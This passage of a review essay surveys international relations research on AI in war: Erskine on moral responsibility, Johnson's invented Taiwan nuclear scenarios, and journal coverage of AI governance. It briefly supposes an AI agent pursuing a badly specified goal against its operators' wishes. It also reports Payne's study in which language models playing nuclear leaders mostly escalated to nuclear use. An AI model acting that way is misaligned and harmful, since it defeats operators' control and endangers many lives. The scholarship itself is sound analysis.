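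A later RIS article, *Decentred dereliction in digital international relations* (Hirblinger, Hoffmann and Lidén, 2025), shows how easily responsibility moves the other way. The researchers analysed 44 policy and guidance documents on "PeaceTech", digital tools for preventing conflict and building peace, and spoke to people who monitor hate speech in Sri Lanka and signs of conflict in South Sudan. They found that the guidance assigns abstract risks to international organisations and passes personal risks down to local users, who have the least protection. Monitors may have to choose between sending a report that puts them at risk and dropping out, and if enough drop out, the project fails.

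Erskine's misplaced responsibility mostly involves things that cannot bear a duty. In Hirblinger and colleagues' case, the misplaced responsibility falls on real moral agents, and every document that assigns it may sound reasonable. It is therefore not enough to insist that a human is responsible without also asking whether that human can do anything about the risk.

The hypothetical form of the error concerns a machine that has passed Erskine's test. Some designers hope to build weapons that are both fully autonomous and reliably ethical. She thinks this goal is close to incoherent, because an agent that can choose its own reasons can choose to break the rules. It would also lack some human motives for restraint in war. It would feel no pity for the enemy, though no hatred either, and it would not spare prisoners in the hope of being spared, because it would not value being shown mercy.

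Erskine adds that such a machine would not be shaped by social norms as soldiers and states are, because an algorithm contains only a fixed snapshot of those norms. This argument has become less convincing now that language models learn from an enormous amount of human writing and can adopt a role, follow its conventions and adjust when somebody objects. Her caution is still justified, because nobody knows whether those norms would still bind a machine that was free to revise them.

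### From the sentry post to the cabinet room

Erskine has since applied the argument to the decision to start a war. Her January 2026 article with Steven Miller of Harvard appeared in *Cambridge Forum on AI: Law and Governance*, not in RIS, and introduces a special issue with 13 other articles. BISA also held a roundtable on the subject in June, listed as *Computer Says “War”?* (2026).

Erskine and Miller see two ways for AI to influence such a decision. A state might automate its defences, and two countries' underwater drones, for instance, could then start a fight that neither government ordered. Or leaders might consult software that estimates threats and predicts what an enemy will do. They cite reports that a consultancy and contractors working with American special forces have already tested tools for predicting attacks. They also note that Anthropic, Meta and OpenAI agreed in late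 2024 to supply models for American defence work, and that in February 2025 Google dropped its pledge not to build AI for weapons.

Erskine and Miller conclude from this that a direct role for AI in decisions on war is "imminent and inevitable", although they later concede that the proposal "remains speculative". The agreements show that officials will have the tools, but not that a president will rely on one when deciding whether to invade, and Erskine and Miller give no example of a government that has done so.

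In the same special issue, Erskine and Jenny Davis argue that a state that builds AI into these decisions may become worse at institutional learning, which means reviewing its own conduct and changing its rules. In the RIS article, institutional learning was a main piece of evidence that states can reflect at all. If both arguments are right, AI could weaken one of the capacities that make a state a moral agent. Britain, for example, held a long inquiry into its reasons for invading Iraq in 2003. If a war began with a model's unexplained forecast, investigators would have much less to examine.

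Other contributors are more hopeful. Karina Vold thinks decision-support software could help commanders reason, partly because it doesn't get tired. Mitja Sienknecht proposes an oversight body through which designated people would take responsibility for decisions that can't otherwise be attributed to anyone. This would at least give the public somebody to question. By Erskine's reasoning, though, the leader who ordered the war was responsible all along, and the new body might become one more thing to blame.

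Both of Erskine's articles set aside the fear that AI will escape human control and threaten humanity's existence, because she thinks it distracts from nearer dangers. Erskine and Miller make an exception for nuclear weapons. Otherwise, they say, the danger is that machines will seem to have judgement and leaders will be tempted to hand decisions over to them. They also say it is "unfounded" to claim that human-level AI has arrived or is close, a claim of their own that the AI agents of late 2026 have made harder to maintain.

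The nearer danger is real, but it is no reason to dismiss the danger of losing control of AI. Whether people can blame a machine is a separate question from whether they can control it. An AI agent that has no reasons of its own and doesn't qualify as a moral agent could still pursue a badly specified goal against its operators' wishes.

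## Nuclear rivalry, global governance and the contrast with other journals

Leaders can lose control of a war even when they keep control of their AI. Johnson (2024), in *Revisiting the ‘stability–instability paradox’ in AI-enabled warfare*, argues that AI makes this more likely between nuclear powers, because a small clash could escalate to a nuclear exchange that neither side wanted.

### Two versions of a Cold War idea

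In 1999, a year after India and Pakistan both tested nuclear weapons, Pakistani soldiers seized mountain positions near Kargil, on the Indian side of the line dividing Kashmir. India fought for about two months to retake them but kept its troops and aircraft on its own side.

The American political scientist Glenn Snyder described the stability–instability paradox in 1961. If each of two states can still destroy the other after being struck first, neither will start an all-out war. Each can then expect its rival to tolerate a good deal before risking one, so raids, proxy wars and land grabs become more tempting. Snyder thought the same confidence might even make states more willing to use a few nuclear weapons.

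Johnson takes two versions of the paradox from Christopher Watterson, who applied them to Kargil. In the "red-line model", fear of nuclear war keeps both sides from escalating past a certain point, so there is almost no risk that a raid will lead to a nuclear strike. Johnson says most strategists and policymakers think this way.

In the "brinkmanship model", there is no reliable limit on escalation, and states exploit that risk. A leader can't credibly threaten national suicide over a mountain ridge, but can credibly start a fight that might get out of hand and hope that the other side backs down first. The economist Thomas Schelling called this a "threat that leaves something to chance". Such threats are especially dangerous because leaders in a crisis tend to see their own moves as restrained and the same moves by the enemy as hostile, as the political scientist Robert Jervis observed.

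### How Johnson brings in AI

Johnson's most fully argued step draws on Jervis's analogy that better brakes would not make a game of Chicken safer, because the drivers would go faster to frighten each other as much as before. AI can improve early warning and help commanders follow a crisis, but Johnson expects rival states to offset that extra safety by taking bigger risks. This reasoning applies to leaders who want to frighten a rival, but the same improvements would make a leader without that aim safer.

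Johnson then argues that AI can make a clash more dangerous in three ways. It leaves people less time to think, it adds confusion when many automated systems act at once, and it creates new misunderstandings because people and machines reason differently. He has some real evidence about confusion. Israel's intelligence services had superb surveillance in 2023 and still misjudged Hamas, much as they had misjudged the Arab armies in 1973. This shows that more data need not bring more understanding, but not that AI makes matters worse. He supports most of the rest of his argument with two invented stories set around Taiwan in 2030.

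In the first, a Taiwanese patrol boat collides with and sinks an uncrewed Chinese surveillance vessel at 06:30. Deepfakes and cyberattacks follow, and China's nuclear missile launchers begin to move. At 07:20 an American AI system, rushed into service before testing was complete, recommends a show of force, and the White House sends an autonomous bomber over the Taiwan Strait. China's equivalent system detects a surge in American military communications, predicts an attack and recommends striking first with conventional weapons. China's leaders agree at 07:50. At 07:55, 85 minutes after the collision, the American system recommends a limited nuclear strike. Millions die, and the designers cannot fully explain the systems' recommendations.

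The second story begins with a Chinese invasion of Taiwan. A swarm of Chinese drones, out of contact with its controllers, cripples an American aircraft carrier. The United States bombs the naval base on Hainan that houses China's nuclear-armed submarines. China thinks the United States is trying to destroy its nuclear deterrent, so it attacks American bases in Japan and Guam and explodes a nuclear weapon high above the sea off Hawaii as a warning.

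Johnson says he is illustrating and testing the red-line model, not predicting anything, and he admits that scenarios of this kind use "non-falsifiable hypotheses". Yet he concludes that his stories support the brinkmanship model and add to the evidence on the paradox. They can't do either, because he decided how they would end. He also criticises other scholars for relying on a few convenient cases, mainly India and Pakistan and the Cold War superpowers. That criticism applies even more strongly to his own two cases, because he invented them and both end in nuclear use.

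His stories are more useful for showing what AI contributes. In both, leaders choose to use nuclear weapons, in a hurry and with a poor idea of what the other side intends, and no weapon goes off by accident. In the second, the most dangerous step is bombing the submarine base, which would have terrified Beijing no matter who had crippled the carrier. Barry Posen warned in 1990, well before modern AI, that conventional attacks could threaten an enemy's nuclear forces in this way. An invasion of Taiwan is also much larger than the low-level clashes the paradox is about. The first story supports Johnson better, and its danger is much the same as Erskine and Miller's, that leaders will hand their judgement over to software.

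Johnson asks that scenarios be empirically plausible, but his first contains some slips. It includes a Taiwanese presidential election in early 2030, when elections are due in 2028 and 2032. The leaders authorise the nuclear exchange on 12 December, although the crisis that causes it happens on the morning of 14 June. These slips don't affect the argument, but they are a reminder that nobody can check an invented war against the historical record.

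He recommends such stories for war games and for teaching officers, which seems sensible. He also suggests training AI models on them to make up for the shortage of historical data. That could backfire, because a model trained on many plausible accounts of Taiwan crises ending in nuclear war may come to predict that outcome. In his first story, things go wrong because an adviser predicts a nuclear war.

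### The case against Johnson, and newer evidence

Deterrence theorists can reply that uncertainty makes leaders careful. Kenneth Waltz, the best-known defender of this view, argued that states with nuclear weapons behave cautiously because they cannot be sure of controlling what happens next. If so, a president who distrusts both sides' AI systems has one more reason to avoid a fight. The record so far supports Waltz. No one used nuclear weapons when China and the Soviet Union fought on their border in 1969, when India and Pakistan fought at Kargil, or when India and Pakistan attacked each other with missiles and drones for four days in May 2025.

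But Johnson would also expect this record if the risk in each crisis were small but real. If each crisis had a 2 per cent chance of ending in nuclear use, ten of them would still all pass safely about four times in five. The record is therefore little help in choosing between the two models, and a 2 per cent risk of nuclear war is far too high to ignore.

Other scholars doubt that the paradox exists. Francesco Bailo and Benjamin Goldsmith criticize researchers for interpreting the history of a few rivalries through the theory and then treating that history as confirmation. Mark Bell and Nicholas Miller raise the possibility that existing conflict leads states to seek nuclear weapons, rather than the reverse. If the effect doesn't exist, AI can't strengthen it, but AI could still make a war between nuclear powers harder to stop.

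More recently, Horowitz (2026) argues in *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability* that AI's effect on stability may change as people gain knowledge and experience of it. This fits Johnson's first story fairly well, because both governments in it deploy software they have barely tested. If so, the danger could shrink with practice, but armies keep replacing their software, and experience with one model may be a poor guide to the next.

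Kenneth Payne of King's College London came closer to a test in *AI Arms and Influence* (2026), since unlike Johnson he did not write the endings. He had leading language models play the leaders of rival nuclear powers in simulated crises. In nearly all the games, at least one side used a tactical nuclear weapon, and threats led to escalation more often than to compliance. But the models had only the information in the game and no officials to argue with, while a real government could overrule its software. The results are a good reason not to let a model command nuclear forces, but weaker evidence of what would happen if a model advised a frightened president.

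### What else RIS has published

In the anniversary issue, Mark Lacy's *The future of control/The control of the future* (2024) also uses fiction to think about war, but its subject is much wider. Lacy argues that societies in 2074 will still struggle over order and control, but with many more technologies and many more people able to cause trouble. He adapts the Russia expert Mark Galeotti's phrase "weaponisation of everything" into the "weaponisation of everywhere". In one film he discusses, saboteurs take control of Tesla cars and crash them into one another to block the roads. Lacy thinks an official from 1924 would recognise today's worries about terrorism, sabotage and pandemics but be startled by how many actors and devices are now involved. AI is one of those technologies, and it may let small groups do what only states could do before. He also allows that climate change might break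 the whole pattern, so it is hard to imagine a 2074 that would prove him wrong.

*Great power competition for global leadership in artificial intelligence (AI)*, by Landwehr-Matlé, Oppermann and Lambach, reconstructs the official stories that the United States and China tell about AI. These stories can have effects of their own. If both governments describe AI as a race, each has a reason to fear slowing down, and an official who proposes a joint safety rule may look naive. Showing that this happens would require connecting the stories to decisions about budgets or export controls. Without that evidence, the governments may only be describing a rivalry that would exist anyway.

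RIS has published little on the global governance of AI. None of the 18 research articles in *FirstView articles*, Cambridge University Press' list of advance articles from January to April 2025, has AI in its title. The closest is "A theory of international technology regulation". Bode and Huelss discuss the UN talks on autonomous weapons, but governance is not their main subject.

By a rough count, the journal has published five articles mainly about AI since 2018, on autonomous weapons, machine learning in government, moral responsibility, nuclear rivalry and great-power competition. At least three more deal partly with AI or related digital technology, including Lacy's article and those on human agency in targeting and digital tools for peacebuilding. None of the eight is mainly about governing AI internationally. The count is a minimum because it relies on titles and summaries from the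 anniversary issue, the 2025 list of advance articles and work promoted by BISA, and does not cover every issue to late 2026.

The gap is surprising, because governments have given scholars plenty to study. In *AI Technologies and International Relations*, a 2024 survey in the *RUSI Journal*, Bode observes that most international organisations now have an AI initiative. Many of the resulting principles are vague. For example, the OECD wants AI systems to pose no unreasonable safety risk but doesn't specify which risks are reasonable. A constructivist could write a very good RIS article about who ends up deciding which risks are reasonable.

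### The same subjects in other journals

Johnson had already written about nuclear escalation for BISA's other journal, the *European Journal of International Security*. In "Inadvertent escalation in the age of intelligence machines" (2022), he asked whether AI could turn a conventional war into a nuclear one by mistake. His method there was more traditional, which shows that the subject can be studied without fiction. He took Cold War explanations of escalation, such as the security dilemma and the fog of war, and used existing research to consider how AI might affect each.

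*International Security*, an American journal, published Avi Goldfarb and Jon Lindsay's "Prediction and judgment" in 2022. They used a method from economics to examine whether AI will replace people in war. When the price of one good falls, the things people use with it become more valuable. By the same reasoning, machine learning makes prediction easier, so armies will need more good data and more judgement about what matters. They draw their evidence from military tasks, some with plentiful data and clear aims and others with neither. A supply depot can forecast how many tyres it will need, but a general deciding whether an enemy is bluffing has few past cases to learn from.

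They conclude that wars fought with AI will be full of delay and organisational friction, not fast and robotic. Johnson cites them to support his view that war will remain human. But if they are right, governments are unlikely to go from a sunken boat to a nuclear strike in 85 minutes on the advice of software.

Articles in *International Organization* have approached AI in at least two ways. In "Hacking nuclear stability" (2023), Jacquelyn Schneider, Benjamin Schechter and Rachael Shaffer used a war game with 580 players to study how new technology affects decisions about nuclear weapons. They varied whether each team could hack its rival's nuclear command system and whether its own was vulnerable. Fear of being hacked did not push teams into striking first with nuclear weapons. Teams that could hack the other side tended to become overconfident and attack its nuclear forces more aggressively,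 while vulnerable teams were drawn towards automation. The game was about cyber weapons, but it bears directly on Johnson's expectation that confusion will cause escalation, because misplaced confidence was the bigger danger in the game.

The journal's other approach is more speculative. In 2025 it invited short essays on world order and published 15 of the 208 it received. According to *The Future of Global Governance and World Order* (Leeds, Mosley and colleagues, 2025), one contributor, Weymouth, argues that existing economic institutions cannot govern AI and platform companies. The argument is theoretical and starts from the alliances that big technology firms are forming with particular governments. Weymouth thinks these firms, each allied to its own government, may prefer restrictions, whereas economists of world politics have usually expected large international firms to favour open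 markets. An essay like this would have suited RIS and filled the gap on governance.

*International Studies Review* ran a broad forum on AI and international relations, *AI IR* (2024), by Baele, Bukhari and colleagues. Its seven contributors ask how far AI is revolutionising world politics, and they answer mostly by reviewing other people's research. The opening essay, Baele and Bukhari's *Charting AI IR*, finds that AI mostly sharpens existing rivalries and inequalities, because the states best placed to use it are already powerful. It also reports Horowitz's argument that no state is likely to dominate by getting military AI first, because AI is spreading so widely through civilian life that any lead would probably be short. That is a problem for Johnson's first story, in which the race to be first leads states to deploy untested systems.

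*International Affairs*, the journal of the London think tank Chatham House, covers both ethics and governance. In January 2026 it published Johnson's article on AI and ethics in military crises. Two months later it published an article on the global governance of AI infrastructure, according to the contents list in IDFR's *International Affairs* (2026), from the library of Malaysia's diplomatic institute.

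### Does RIS lean one way?

In her survey, Bode finds four established themes in IR research on AI: the balance of power, governance, disinformation and ethics. Researchers on the balance of power mostly fit AI into existing ideas and see little need for new ones. In *Theories of AI and the Necessity of Moving Between Disciplines*, Burton defends some of this approach, pointing out that the security dilemma is still a useful starting point. Bode also identifies three newer lines of work, in which scholars treat technology as a product of society, question the idea of an AI arms race, or study technology companies and the Global South instead of great powers.

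Most of the journal's AI articles are about ethics or belong to the newer work. Amoore treats machine learning as part of politics, Landwehr-Matlé and colleagues examine how governments describe their rivalry, and the peacebuilding researchers studied users in the Global South. Bode says ethics is not the most prominent of the four themes in IR, yet Erskine's article on it is among the most substantial in RIS. Johnson is a partial exception. Only he writes directly about the balance of power, and his theory comes from Cold War deterrence, but his method is close to Lacy's.

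RIS leans towards constructivist, critical and normative work on AI, though eight articles are a small sample and Bode, who co-wrote one of them, does not compare journals. The 18 advance articles from 2025 suggest a similar leaning. Two have realism in their titles, but none of the titles mentions an experiment, a dataset or statistics. Better data would help, but the TRIP project at William & Mary, an American university, which classifies articles by theory and method, did not include RIS among its original twelve journals. It did include *International Organization* and *International Security*.

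There is a reasonable case for the leaning. There have been no wars between nuclear powers armed with AI, so nobody can run statistics on them. Christopher Whyte, Scott Cuomo and Benjamin Jensen, writing in the forum Baele and colleagues put together, also think the biggest effects of AI will depend more on institutions and social habits than on the machines. They recall that early researchers on cyber conflict reasoned from what the technology could do, without much evidence, and helped spread phrases like "cyber Pearl Harbor". Scholars who ask what gunners and visa officers do with a new system are less likely to repeat that mistake.

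The complaint is that RIS authors seldom say what would prove them wrong. In its Winter 2026 issue, *International Security* published "Deception and Detection: Why Artificial Intelligence Empowers Cyber Defense over Offense", listed in IDFR's *International Security* (2026). A few years of poor results for cyber defenders could refute the claim in that title, but Amoore's broader claim about politics offers no such test.

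Researchers can still test the claims in conceptual articles. They could give the same simulated Taiwan crisis to 60 teams of officials, half of them with an AI adviser, and record how long each team deliberated and whether it used nuclear weapons. If the teams with the adviser took longer and escalated less, Johnson would have to give up at least one of his three mechanisms.
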